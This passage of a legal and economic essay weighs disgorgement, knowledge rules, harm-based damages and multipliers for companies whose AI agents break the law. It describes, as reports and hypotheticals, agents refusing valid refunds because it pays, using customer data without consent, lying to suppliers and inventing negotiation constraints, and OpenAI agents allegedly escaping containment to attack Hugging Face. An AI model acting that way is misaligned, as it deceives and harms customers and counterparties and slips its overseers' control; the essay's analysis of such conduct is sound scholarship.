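But Bonta isn't arguing for strict disgorgement. The state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Only the word "missed" allows for the possibility that the company didn't know. If California wins on these allegations, the result will support taking profits from a company that understood the risk, which is much less controversial.

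It is also hard to say which profits are at stake. Breaking into Hugging Face brought in no obvious revenue. On Gordon-Tapiero's theory, the gain would be what OpenAI saved by running tests without proper containment and monitoring. The state could also seek the money earned by bringing models to market sooner, or from customers who would not have subscribed without the assurances about safety. These approaches could produce very different sums, and a court would have to decide which gains the unlawful conduct caused.

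Florida had already asked for disgorgement from OpenAI in a suit over ChatGPT filed on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists strict liability among the state's grounds, alongside negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida could therefore win without proving what OpenAI knew. But a successful strict liability claim over a dangerous product normally leads to damages, so an award of profits on that ground would be unusual.

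Both states are suing a developer. OpenAI was also running the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which puts it closer to a deployer's position. But a retailer that licenses someone else's model knows far less about how that model behaves than its developer does.

### Is it fair to take money from the innocent?

The obvious objection to strict disgorgement is that it is unfair. A retailer might choose a model with a good record on honesty, give it a lawful task, and then lose $2 million because of decisions no person made.

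One answer is that somebody innocent has to bear the loss. If the retailer keeps the money, 40,000 customers go without refunds they were owed, even though the retailer, unlike them, had a say in which agent handled their claims and had access to its logs. This argument is very strong for refunds.

This view is less convincing when nobody has lost money and the company has already spent the gain. Suppose the retailer in the advert example mistakes its extra $300,000 for the result of ordinary good trading and spends it on a staff bonus that it would not otherwise have paid. An order to give up $300,000 would then leave the retailer $300,000 worse off than if the agent had obeyed the law, so it would lose more than a windfall.

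The law on mistaken payments has a defence for this, called change of position, which Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan mention. Someone who relied on a payment in good faith may return less if returning all of it would leave them with a loss. But to decide whether a company acted in good faith, a court has to ask what its managers knew, which strict disgorgement was supposed to avoid. The best compromise is probably to allow the defence and make the company prove it. The agency then wouldn't have to prove what the managers knew, and the question would come up only if the company raised the defence.

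Honest mistakes cause a smaller problem. A careful agent might wrongly refuse 500 valid $50 claims and wrongly pay 500 invalid ones. The errors would cancel out, leaving the retailer with no overall gain, but a rule that takes every unlawful gain would still cost it $25,000. That is right for refunds, since a shop can't settle its debt to one customer by pointing to a gift it made to another. But the retailer would end up worse off than it would with a flawless agent, which no retailer has.

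Disgorgement also carries a stigma, since a company that pays exactly its net gain may still appear in the news alongside people like Sripetch. The claim that disgorgement doesn't punish is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling, which treated the SEC's version as a penalty for the purpose of time limits. An agency could reduce the stigma and recover the same amount by suing an innocent deployer the way the SEC sues a relief defendant, claiming the money without accusing the company of anything. But a company that knew all along could then pass itself off as innocent, hand back its profit and escape any penalty.

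## The view that only knowing wrongdoers should lose their profits

Strict disgorgement takes the full profit from a company even if it had no suspicion that its AI agent was breaking the law. Under a knowledge rule, a company loses the full profit only if it knew of the unlawful conduct or of a serious risk of it. Any other company pays the ordinary price of what it took and keeps the rest of its profit.

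For refunds, the two rules give almost the same result. The retailer owes its customers the $2 million whatever its managers knew. The rules differ if it used that money to buy extra stock and made another $300,000 selling it. A retailer that knew about the refusals would lose the $300,000 as well, while an innocent one would keep it and perhaps pay some interest. The gap is wider in the advert example, where the agent used purchase histories without consent. There, an innocent retailer would pay $50,000 and a knowing one the full $300,000.

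### Why go easier on the innocent?

Imagine a logger with a faulty map who cuts down a neighbour's trees by mistake. The trees were worth $5,000 standing. The logger turns them into furniture and makes $30,000. American courts have long charged an honest trespasser for the trees and a deliberate one for more, and most people would probably agree with them. The neighbour lost trees, and the rest of the money came from carpentry. Supporters of a knowledge rule see the deployer of an AI agent as someone with a faulty map. (The comparison flatters the deployer a little. A map doesn't go looking for places where the boundary is unclear, but an agent told to maximise profit may well discover that refusing valid claims pays.)

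Lockhart (2025), writing about trademark law, describes a longstanding principle that only especially bad actors should have to pay more than compensation. Congress once made a similar distinction. In the 1880s the Supreme Court left a carpet maker with six cents after a rival copied its patented design, and in 1887 Congress responded by letting design owners claim an infringer's total profit on the article. Samuelson and Gergen, in *The Disgorgement Remedy of Design Patent Law*, recount that the House report on the bill said it would spare dealers who sold copied goods unknowingly. Only the manufacturers, and dealers who conspired with them, would have to pay.

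A retailer that licenses someone else's AI model looks a bit like one of those dealers. But the carpet dealer's supplier had already done the copying when it made the carpets, whereas the retailer's agent refuses the refunds in the retailer's own business and on the retailer's instructions.

Lockhart's principle also has old exceptions. *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars* (Laycock, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), filed in the *Sripetch* case, cites *Keech v. Sandford* (1726). In *Keech*, a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child and granted it to the child's trustee instead. The trustee had caused the child no loss but still had to hand over the profits. The judge admitted that this "may seem hard". Trustees are a special case, though, because unlike a shop dealing with customers, they promise to put someone else's interests first.

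Full disgorgement is also less severe than it sounds, at least when courts apply it properly. Laycock and colleagues describe a case in which MGM made a film from a script plagiarised from a play, and the Supreme Court approved an award of 20% of the film's profits because the rest came from things other than the play. If a plagiarist can keep 80%, an innocent deployer could hope to keep the part of its profit that came from its own work.

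Samuelson and Gergen point out that disgorgement generally leaves wrongdoers no worse off than if they had obeyed the law, which matters for the claim that strict rules would discourage companies from using agents at all. Suppose an agent would lawfully save a company $400,000 a year, with a one in ten chance of also making $1 million unlawfully. If a court would take exactly $1 million, the company still comes out $400,000 ahead and should use the agent. If the court would take $1.5 million, the expected cost of the mistake is $50,000, plus legal fees. That might deter a company with tiny savings, but not this one. So the worry about discouraging useful deployment is mostly about courts getting the sum wrong, and about gains that an innocent company has already spent.

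The argument from fairness is stronger. An honest company that pays for what it took has fully compensated its victims, and it is hard to see why it deserves to lose more.

### Section 51 and the known risk

The fullest American statement of a knowledge rule is section 51 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements as summaries of case law. They don't bind courts, but courts often follow them. ALI's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Restitution and Restitution 3d* (2026) reports that the justices relied on section 51, among others, in *Sripetch*. (The case didn't test the part about knowledge.)

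Section 51 defines a "conscious wrongdoer" as someone who gains from misconduct and either knows of the wrong or acts despite a known risk of violating the claimant's rights. Such a person owes the net profit attributable to the wrong, including later gains that aren't too remote, such as the retailer's Christmas profit. Everyone else owes at least the market value of what they obtained, which may be the reasonable cost of a licence.

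A company that knowingly risks breaking the law has to count as a knowing wrongdoer. Suppose a company wants to use a photo archive that would earn it $300,000. A licence costs $50,000, and the company's lawyer thinks there is a 40% chance that it needs one. If only certainty counted as knowledge, the company could use the archive without a licence. At worst it would later pay the $50,000 it would have paid anyway, so it would never have a reason to buy the licence first.

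The definition of a conscious wrongdoer refers to a risk that the conduct in question violates the claimant's rights. This suggests that the retailer's managers would have to know of a risk that the agent was refusing valid claims, not just that AI agents sometimes go wrong. Every company that uses AI agents has that general knowledge, so if it were enough, every deployer would be a conscious wrongdoer and the knowledge rule would turn into strict disgorgement. Under the narrower reading, a careless manager who never thought about that risk would count as innocent.

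Fiduciaries, such as trustees, must act in someone else's interests, and they owe the full profit regardless of fault. If a wealth manager's AI agent quietly moved clients into funds that paid the firm commissions, the firm could lose every commission even if nobody there knew.

The law treats breaches of contract more leniently. Open Casebook's *Restatement (3d) Restitution 36, 38 and 39* reproduces the section under which a claimant can recover the profit from a breach only if it was deliberate. A retailer whose refusals breached only its own returns policy would have a good argument for keeping the Christmas profit.

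Some lawyers think that even market value can be too much to demand from an innocent defendant. Rotherham, in *Subjective Valuation of Enrichment in Restitution for Wrongs*, argues that in English law a blameless defendant who didn't clearly benefit should be able to argue that what they obtained was worth less to them than its market price. Suppose an agent copies a $40,000 market report that its company would never have bought and barely used. Rotherham would let the company argue for paying less, unless it had been careless. A company that never checks its agent may count as careless and lose that argument.

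### Knowledge in consumer and competition law

Statutes differ on when wrongdoers must give up their profits. In *AMG*, the Supreme Court relied heavily on section 19 of the FTC Act when it stopped the FTC from getting money under section 13(b). Congress had allowed payments under section 19, but with conditions, and the justices doubted that it would have set those conditions if the agency could already get the same money without them.

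One of those conditions concerns knowledge. If a company breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, the agency can go straight to court for consumer redress. Otherwise it must obtain a final cease and desist order and then satisfy a court that the practice was one that "a reasonable man would have known under the circumstances was dishonest or fraudulent".

That test uses the standard of a reasonable person, so the FTC needn't prove what the managers actually thought. It is less clear how the test applies when they didn't know the practice existed. Anyone who saw an agent telling customers that a cracked screen was normal product variation would call that dishonest. The retailer would reply that, in its circumstances, nobody saw it. The FTC would presumably answer that a reasonable retailer would have checked what the agent was telling customers.

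Section 19 allows relief to redress injury to consumers and rules out punitive damages, so it isn't really a disgorgement provision either. The FTC could use it to get the $2 million back for customers, but probably not to take the Christmas profit, even from managers who knew everything.

Section 10 of Germany's Unfair Competition Act lets certain associations and chambers of commerce sue a company for the profit it made from unfair practices at the expense of many buyers. Until October 2023, they had to prove intent. German lawyers use the word to include someone who thinks a violation is possible and accepts it, so the old rule was close to section 51's known-risk standard. But claimants found intent hard to prove. The current text also covers gross negligence, which means carelessness so serious that the company missed what should have been obvious to anyone.

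This change could decide the refund case. A German court might well find it grossly negligent to let an agent refuse 60,000 claims without anyone reading any of the decisions. But a retailer that checked 50 refusals a month and misunderstood what it saw would have been careless at most, and would keep its profit.

American trademark law has moved in the same direction. In *Romag v. Fossil* (2020), a factory in China had put counterfeit magnetic snaps on Fossil's handbags. A jury found that Fossil had shown "callous disregard" for Romag's trademark rights but had not infringed willfully. The Supreme Court held that a trademark owner can recover profits without proving willfulness, though it called the defendant's mental state a highly important consideration. Escovedo and Thompson, in *The Price of Recklessness*, see this as a threat to companies that rely on outside manufacturers. A company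 that relies on an outside AI model is in a similar position.

Copyright owners may not need to prove that an infringer knew he was copying. Laycock and colleagues mention the singer Michael Bolton, who had to give up a share of the profits from a hit that infringed an Isley Brothers song. The Isley Brothers argued that Bolton had copied it subconsciously. If a songwriter has to give up profits from copying he was unaware of, it would be odd to excuse a company because its managers were unaware of what its agent did.

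### What does a company know when its agent keeps a log?

Suppose the log entry for one refund request records that the receipt is valid, but that refusing saves $50 and few customers complain. If no person has read the entry, does the retailer know what it contains?

If a human clerk had written what an AI agent wrote in its log, the company would usually be treated as knowing it, because American law generally attributes to an employer what its employees learn in doing their jobs. A court could treat the agent's log the same way. Gervais and Nay give some support to this in *The Phantom Agent*, noting that courts already attribute knowledge to corporations, which have no minds, sometimes by adding together what several employees knew. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes and not for others. Under that approach, a court might consider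 the log when setting the amount of disgorgement but not when deciding whether to convict anyone.

A clerk knows things and could have told a manager, but it is doubtful whether an AI agent knows anything in that sense. Its unread log is more like an unopened letter. Treating the company as knowing what is in the log would also remove most of the protection that a knowledge rule is supposed to give, because any company whose agent recorded a plan to break the law would count as a knowing wrongdoer, however honest its managers were.

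The retailer would keep some of its profit, because some entries would show honest mistakes. If the agent recognised 30,000 of the valid claims as valid and misread the receipts for the other 10,000, the retailer would be a conscious wrongdoer for three quarters of the refusals and would lose $225,000 of its $300,000 Christmas profit.

A court could instead ask what the managers knew. This is the most faithful version of the rule, but it fits badly with how companies use agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) observes that agents make countless decisions that no human thinks of, reviews or approves, and that this is the purpose of delegating to them. No manager will know that an agent refused one $50 claim, but managers may know about a pattern of refusals, for example from a monthly report showing that refunds have fallen sharply.

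Warnings matter a great deal under this view. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses the California case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times, and several people had told Knoller that they were dangerous. The jury convicted her, although nobody suggested that she wanted the neighbour to die. A criminal case about a death is very different from a dispute over refunds, but a retailer that has had 30 complaints about the same kind of refusal would also struggle to say that it was unaware of the risk.

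Gervais and Nay think that published research can narrow the room for such denials. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, their agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. A company that knows of such results, and still sends an agent to negotiate without safeguards, will find it harder to call a lie unforeseeable. But it has to know of them. Gervais and Nay accept that recklessness requires actual awareness, and a small retailer may never have heard of these experiments. (Claude Code, an AI coding tool, largely designed and ran them and did the preliminary evaluation, so they could do with a repeat by someone else.)

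In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law avoid asking about mental states. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to act reasonably. They argue that a company shouldn't get a lighter duty by replacing a person with software. They cite a 2023 Senate bill that would have applied a similar rule in securities law, making companies liable for what their AI does unless they took reasonable steps to prevent it.

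This would make the retailer's case much simpler. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have checked some of the refusals, and the answer is surely yes.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers what people actually thought mainly to protect their liberty and to avoid scaring them away from valuable activity. An AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't get scared. That is true, but a knowledge rule protects the company, and the people who run it can be scared away from using an agent. Their proposal also concerns who is liable, not how much the liable party should pay. Someone could accept an objective standard for liability and still think that a careless company should pay market value and that only a knowing one should pay its full profit.

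### Unread logs and willful blindness

The law can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company called Pentalpha bought an SEB deep fryer in Hong Kong that carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no infringement. Pentalpha sold the fryers to American retailers and later said it hadn't known about SEB's patent.

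The Supreme Court held that willful blindness can count as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate action to avoid learning it. A lower court had asked only whether the defendant, Pentalpha, was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Court considered that test too loose but upheld the verdict because Pentalpha's conduct met the stricter one.

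Suppose an employee reads 20 refusals in the refund logs in March and finds that 13 were wrong. The employee tells a manager, who orders the checks to stop and has the logs deleted every night. The manager has good reason to believe that the agent is refusing valid claims, and has acted to avoid finding out more. A court could easily call this willful blindness.

The retailer in the original example did much less. Its managers never opened the logs, perhaps because it didn't occur to them. If they had no suspicion, they didn't believe the system was probably breaking the law. They also did nothing to avoid the facts, which were in a file they could have opened at any time. However careless that was, it probably falls outside *Global-Tech*.

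The cases in between are harder. For example, complaints might triple, and a manager might suspect the agent but decide not to check the logs. The manager may have the necessary belief, but it is debatable whether deciding not to look is a deliberate action. Trial courts have disagreed over a similar question in patent law, about companies that tell their engineers not to read other firms' patents.

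Some lawyers describe willful blindness more loosely. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may infer culpability when a company deliberately declines to run available tests on an opaque system. They also quote the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, under which awareness of a high probability that something is true counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes otherwise. The Code doesn't require any deliberate action, so it might cover the manager who suspected the agent, though it wouldn't cover one who suspected nothing.

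Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a law firm's warning to clients, says that agents' logs and audit trails may later help prove willful blindness. Its examples include an agent that uses patented features after someone has raised a concern, and records showing that a company bypassed or suppressed a review. In those cases, someone had noticed a problem or obstructed a check. An unread log with no warning attached proves what the agent did, but is little evidence of what the managers believed.

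Section 51 is easier to satisfy than *Global-Tech*, because a known risk is enough and the claimant needn't prove deliberate avoidance. The manager who suspected the agent and carried on would be a conscious wrongdoer, and the retailer would lose its Christmas profit. If no manager suspected anything, the retailer would repay the $2 million and keep the $300,000, even though someone could have read a hundred log entries in an afternoon.

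## The view that companies should pay for the harm, not the gain

Many economists would charge the company for the harm, regardless of what its managers knew or what it earned. The refund retailer would pay $2.5 million, which is $500,000 more than it gained. A manager who expects the company to pay that much has a good reason to spend an afternoon reading the logs.

Charging for harm also leaves companies free to do things that benefit them more than they hurt anyone else. Suppose a supermarket's AI agent sends delivery lorries through a town at night, when a local rule bans them. This saves the supermarket $120,000 a year, and the residents lose sleep they value at $30,000. If the supermarket has to pay the residents $30,000, they will be no worse off. It will keep the lorries running because it is still $90,000 ahead. If the lorries saved only $20,000, it would stop them. Disgorgement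 would take the saving in both cases, so the supermarket would have no reason to run the lorries even when everyone could come out ahead.

Lawyers usually think of damages as a way to compensate victims. Visscher explains in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that economists see compensation as a way to keep the total cost of accidents and of preventing them as low as possible. A company that has to pay for other people's losses will treat those losses like its own costs.

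This works only if the company pays for all the harm, but few customers will sue over $62.50. Supporters of this view therefore need class actions, or a public agency that can collect for everyone.

### Small mistakes about the gain

The best-known argument against taking the gain is that courts may underestimate it. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, imagine someone who gains $1,000 from a harmful act. If a court estimates the gain at $950 and takes that amount, the wrongdoer keeps $50, so the act is still worth committing whether it does $2,000 or $200,000 of harm.

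The same thing could happen with refunds. Suppose the logs are missing for 2,000 of the 40,000 valid claims. If the court counts only the other 38,000, it will estimate the gain at $1.9 million, and the retailer will keep $100,000 after disgorgement despite causing $2.5 million of harm. If the court charges for harm instead, it will estimate the harm at about $2.4 million, and the retailer will still lose nearly $400,000 by refusing the claims. The retailer would break even only if the court missed a fifth of the harm.

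In Polinsky and Shavell's simple model, each person decides whether to commit one act, knowing exactly how much they will gain and how much harm they will cause. They care only about the money they can expect to make, and refrain if they expect to break even. Every act is detected. Courts make random errors in estimating gain and harm, and these errors are independent of each other and average zero. The wrongdoer's gain counts towards social welfare like anyone else's.

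They first apply a negligence rule, under which a court orders payment only if it thinks the act did more harm than good. If courts make no mistakes, the two measures work equally well. If courts make mistakes that nobody can predict, charging for harm always works better. A court that overestimates a gain may conclude that the act was worthwhile and order nothing, so high estimates tend not to result in awards, and the awards that courts do order are too low on average. If wrongdoers can predict the mistakes, neither measure is better in every case, because an award that is too low sometimes allows an act that was worth doing. But charging for harm still works better if the errors about harm are small enough, whereas even tiny errors about gain can have serious consequences.

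To show how much court errors matter, Polinsky and Shavell simulate a million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. When courts make no errors, total gains exceed total harms by $16.7 million. When courts can misjudge each gain and harm by up to $1, that surplus falls by 32% if they take the gain and by less than 1% if they charge for the harm. If courts charge for the harm, even errors of up to $25 reduce the surplus by only 4%.

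The 32% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because it comes from people who break the law to gain $1. In the simulation, courts underestimate about a third of the gains by $1, and everyone who stands to keep that dollar commits the act. If courts added $1 to every award, nearly all of the loss would disappear.

Wrongdoers also face legal fees and damage to their reputations. Huang (2016) points out in *The Equipoise Effect* that perfect disgorgement leaves a wrongdoer indifferent between breaking the law and obeying it, so either of these further losses can be enough to deter it. A retailer that expected to keep $100,000 could easily spend that much on lawyers.

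Polinsky and Shavell accept that taking the gain plus an extra amount might even be better than charging for the harm, because smaller awards should cost less to administer. They cite research that put legal fees and related expenses at nearly a dollar for every dollar of liability in American injury cases not involving cars. Their main objection is therefore to taking only the gain, and a court could meet it by adding an extra amount, without measuring the harm precisely.

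Disgorgement has a different problem under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. Even if a court measured every gain perfectly, taking the gain would stop the night lorries as well as the refused refunds, because nobody could profit from any harmful act. Polinsky and Shavell add that the law doesn't appear to combine strict liability with taking the gain, but the rule on insiders' short-term trades is a counterexample.

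Refunds are closer to strict liability, since the retailer owes them regardless of fault. A court's unpredictable mistakes in estimating the gain therefore do less damage to disgorgement. The court would overestimate the gain about as often as it underestimated it, so the retailer could expect only to break even. The danger is that the retailer can foresee an underestimate, for example because it has deleted its logs.

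### Where the gain comes from

The remedy that deters a company depends on whether the gain or the harm is larger. This table assumes that courts measure both correctly and that the company always pays. For the adverts, it counts the harm as the $1 that each of the 50,000 customers would have accepted for the use of their purchase history.

| Example | Gain | Harm | Left after paying for the harm | Left after disgorgement |
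|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused refunds | $2 million | $2.5 million | –$500,000 | $0 |
| Adverts without consent | $300,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Night deliveries | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $0 |

Charging for harm gives the retailer a strong reason to pay valid claims, while disgorgement only removes its reason to refuse them. In the advert and lorry cases, charging for harm deters nothing, but disgorgement at least removes the incentive to break the law.

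When the money comes directly from the victims, the harm is usually at least as large as the gain. A cartel that adds 25 cents to the price of a drink takes that amount from everyone who still buys one. Other customers go without, and nobody profits from their loss. So charging for harm should deter price fixing as well as refused refunds, provided the cartel pays for all the harm.

The harm from lies to suppliers, like the one that got Claude Opus 5.5 a cheaper soda, is less clear. The new supplier may still have made money on a sale it would otherwise have lost. If so, a court that charged the company only for the supplier's loss would let it keep up to 35 cents a soda.

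### Gains that may not deserve any weight

Polinsky and Shavell count a swindler's profit as a benefit to society, to be weighed against the victims' losses. Many people find this absurd. If fraud has no value worth protecting, the law has no reason to allow the occasional fraud whose profit exceeds the harm it causes.

Economists make an exception when the law regards a benefit as illicit. According to Visscher, damages should then be high enough to deter the act completely. The economist David Friedman objects that calling a benefit illicit assumes that the act is undesirable instead of proving it. Visscher accepts the criticism but replies that deliberate wrongs usually harm victims more than they benefit the wrongdoer, so they would fail the economic test anyway. That reply is enough for refused refunds, which cost customers more than the shop gains.

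Securities fraud can be harder, because the answer depends on when the court measures the harm. In the gold-mine example, the deceived investors ended up ahead. If the court measures harm by their final position, it finds none, and the promoter keeps the whole $600,000. If it measures harm on the day of the sale, the investors overpaid by 60 cents on each of a million shares, so the harm and the gain are both $600,000.

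Another reason to take the gain is that a company should sometimes have to get the owner's consent first. Economists use the distinction between property rules and liability rules developed in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). A property rule forbids taking something without the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets people take it and pay a sum that a court sets. Visscher explains that economists prefer property rules when the parties could easily bargain, because owners know better than a judge what something is worth to them.

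The retailer could easily have asked its customers about the adverts with a tick box. The example assumes that every customer would have accepted $1, but some real customers might have wanted $20. If a court awarded everyone $1, those customers would be left worse off, and the court couldn't tell who they were. Disgorgement gives the retailer less reason to skip the question, because it can no longer profit from doing so. The supermarket, by contrast, would find bargaining much harder, because it would have to reach an agreement with every resident along the route, and any one of them could hold out for more money.

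### When nobody can price the harm

Charging for harm is attractive only if courts can measure it reasonably well, and their mistakes may not cancel out. Huang notes that courts often award nothing for a loss that the victim can't prove with reasonable certainty. In a 1974 case, a New York publisher broke its promise to publish a writer's book, and the state's highest court allowed only nominal damages because it thought the writer's lost royalties were too speculative. If a court treated the time that the retailer's customers spent on hold the same way, it would put the harm at $2 million, the same as the gain, and charging for harm would lose its advantage over disgorgement.

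Some harms have no obvious price. In *Remedies and Incentives in Private and Public Law*, Levmore and Stuntz use the example of illegal police searches, which humiliate people and invade their privacy. The usual American remedy is to keep the evidence out of the suspect's trial, which takes away what the police gained. An AI agent that read customers' private messages to choose adverts would raise the same difficulty. The extra sales might appear in the company's accounts, but a court would struggle to put a figure on the intrusion.

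(Gains can be hard to measure too. When Nebraska took river water that belonged to Kansas, estimates of what Nebraska gained ran from at least $25 million to as much as $61 million.)

Huang suggests that courts could mix the two remedies. Suppose a company gains g by breaking the law and causes harm h. It will pay for the harm with probability p, and will otherwise give up exactly its gain. Giving up the gain leaves it even, so only the chance of paying for the harm affects its decision. The company expects to make p × (g − h), which is positive only when the gain exceeds the harm. With a one in five chance of paying for the harm, the retailer expects to lose $100,000 and pays the refunds, while the supermarket expects to make $18,000 and keeps the lorries running. Both would make the same decisions if they always had to pay for the harm.

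The mixture also works better when the court makes mistakes. If the court estimates the retailer's gain at $1.9 million whenever it orders disgorgement, the retailer still expects to lose $20,000.

But the mixture works only if the company can't predict which remedy it will face. If courts switch to disgorgement whenever a harm is hard to price, a company whose agent reads private messages will know that it can never lose more than its gain. The mixture would then fail for harms that are hard to price, where it is needed most.

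### Charging for the missing precaution

Another problem for disgorgement is that a risky act, such as putting an unchecked agent to work, may never cause harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe an act that brings in $100 and has a 50% chance of doing $500 of harm. If the wrongdoer gives up the $100 only when harm occurs, the act costs $50 on average and is still worth committing. If the wrongdoer pays for the harm instead, the act costs $250 on average and is no longer worthwhile.

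Cooter and Porat (2015), in *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, propose a version of disgorgement that allows for this:

damages = gain from the untaken precaution ÷ probability of liability

In *Torts and Restitution*, Cooter and Porat (2019) apply the formula to a doctor who skips a test that costs 20. Without the test, the patient has a 10% chance of suffering harm of 1,000. Dividing the 20 saved by the 10% chance of harm gives an award of 200. A doctor who skips the test then expects to pay 10% of 200, or 20, which equals the cost of the test. A slightly larger award makes the test the cheaper choice. Ordinary damages would be 1,000, and they think the smaller award might encourage less defensive medicine.

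The doctor earns nothing from the patient's side effects, but a company can profit from its agent's mistakes, and the formula then has to include that profit. Suppose the law requires the retailer to check refusals, which would cost $90,000 a year. An unchecked agent has a 30% chance of refusing the 40,000 valid claims, and a court always finds out if it does. Dividing $90,000 by 0.3 gives damages of $300,000, which the retailer would willingly pay to keep $2 million in refunds. To deter the retailer, the court has to count the refunds as well. The gain from skipping the checks is then $90,000 plus 30% of $2 million, or $690,000. Dividing that by 0.3 gives damages of $2.3 million, which is still less than the $2.5 million of harm.

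These damages lead to efficient care only if the court first finds negligence, meaning that the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Without that step, they lead to too much care. If the doctor's test cost 200, it wouldn't be worth doing, because the expected harm is only 100. But a court that ignored negligence would award 200 ÷ 0.1, or 2,000, and the doctor would do the test to avoid paying.

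The court also has to know what the precaution would have cost and how likely the harm was. If the court puts the patient's risk at 12.5% instead of 10%, it awards 160, and the doctor expects to pay 16, which is 4 less than the test costs. With ordinary damages, the court could put the harm at 300 instead of 1,000 and the doctor would still do the test. Cooter and Porat acknowledge that smaller damages can increase the effect of errors as well as reduce it.

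Levmore and Stuntz think having to calculate such probabilities, which differ between industries and even between defendants, is itself a good reason to prefer ordinary damages. The probabilities may be easier to calculate for AI agents than for doctors. A court could have an expert run the same model on the same claims many times and count how often it goes wrong, if the model is still available and the expert can reproduce how the retailer used it.

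### A cost to pay or a wrong to stop?

Better measurement won't settle whether a company should be allowed to break a rule and pay for the consequences. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, argues that lawmakers should impose a sanction rather than a price when they know what behaviour they want but can't reliably measure the harm from a breach. A sanction makes costs jump as soon as someone breaks the rule. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a short summary of the article, adds that most people obey reasonable legal standards, so the exact size of the penalty may matter less than choosing the right standard.

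That is less reassuring when an AI agent's only instruction is to maximise profit. In its simulated shop, Claude Opus 5 considered whether ignoring a refund email carried a penalty, and an agent that reasons this way may treat every sanction as a price.

American judges have sometimes rejected the idea that a wrongdoer may break the law as long as it pays for the harm. In the Nebraska case, the Supreme Court worried that if a state owed only damages, it could ignore its duty to deliver water whenever it was willing to pay them, so the Court also ordered Nebraska to give up part of its gain. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, in *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages*, quote an earlier opinion in which the Court accepted that citizens may "tolerate some loss in economic efficiency" to deter conduct they find morally offensive.

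*The Domain of Torts* points out that the best number of accidents isn't zero, because banning every activity that might cause one would also remove the benefits of those activities. An agent that misreads one receipt in a thousand is a bit like a careful driver who occasionally hits a gatepost. Preventing the last few errors might cost more than it saves, so it seems enough for the retailer to pay each wronged customer $62.50. It is much harder to call it an accident when an agent recognises a valid claim and refuses it because doing so is profitable.

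The disagreement has little practical importance for refunds, since the harm exceeds the gain and both sides want the refusals to stop. It matters more for the night lorries. An economist would say that the supermarket should keep running them and compensate the residents, because the ban costs the supermarket more than it saves the residents. A town councillor might reply that the town has already decided not to let companies pay to disturb people's sleep.

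## The view that giving up the gain is not enough

The councillor couldn't rely on disgorgement to stop the lorries, because the town won't catch the supermarket every time. Suppose the town catches it in three years out of ten. The supermarket gives up the $120,000 it saved in each of those years but keeps the same amount in each of the other seven, so breaking the rule still earns it an average of $84,000 a year.

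The refund retailer can make the same bet. Let g be its gain and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone discovers the prohibited conduct and successfully sanctions it. If the only sanction is disgorgement, the retailer makes nothing from its refusals when it gets caught and keeps g when it doesn't, so its expected profit is (1 − p)g. With a gain of $2 million and a detection probability of 0.3, that comes to $1.4 million. Apart from legal fees and bad press, at worst it ends up where it would have been if it had obeyed the law.

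To remove the expected profit, the payment has to be larger than the gain. If the retailer pays F whenever it gets caught, it expects to make g − pF, which falls to zero when F = g/p. In this case, F is $2 million ÷ 0.3, or about $6.7 million. Of that, $2 million is disgorgement and the other $4.7 million is a penalty.

If ten retailers each gain $2 million this way and only three are caught, those three would have to pay about $6.7 million each to cover the $20 million that all ten gained. Each of the three could complain that it is paying for the seven that got away. A supporter of the larger payment would answer that all ten took the same gamble and these three lost. That is a good answer to managers who knew what their agents were doing, but a poor one to managers who had no idea, because they never chose to gamble. The size of the payment may, however, affect whether managers choose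 to check what their agents are doing.

### What to multiply, and by how much

Economists call this the multiplier principle. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) traces it to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and credits the economist Gary Becker with making it prominent in 1968. The usual version multiplies the harm instead of the gain, so the retailer would pay $2.5 million ÷ 0.3, or about $8.3 million.

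Whether the lorries keep running depends on which figure the court multiplies. If it starts from the residents' $30,000 of lost sleep, the supermarket pays $100,000 when it gets caught, which costs it $30,000 a year on average, and the lorries keep running. If it starts from the $120,000 gain, the supermarket pays $400,000 when it gets caught and has nothing to gain from running them. The economist and the councillor could therefore both support a multiplier and still disagree about whether the lorries should run.

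Craswell illustrates the multiplier with a firm that has a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste and causing $6 million of damage. The firm could alter its operations to reduce the damage from a leak to $5 million. The alteration would save society an average of $10,000 (1% of $1 million), so it is worth making if it costs less than that. But if the firm has only a 25% chance of being liable for a leak, the alteration reduces its expected payments by just $2,500. Multiplying damages by four raises that reduction to the full $10,000.

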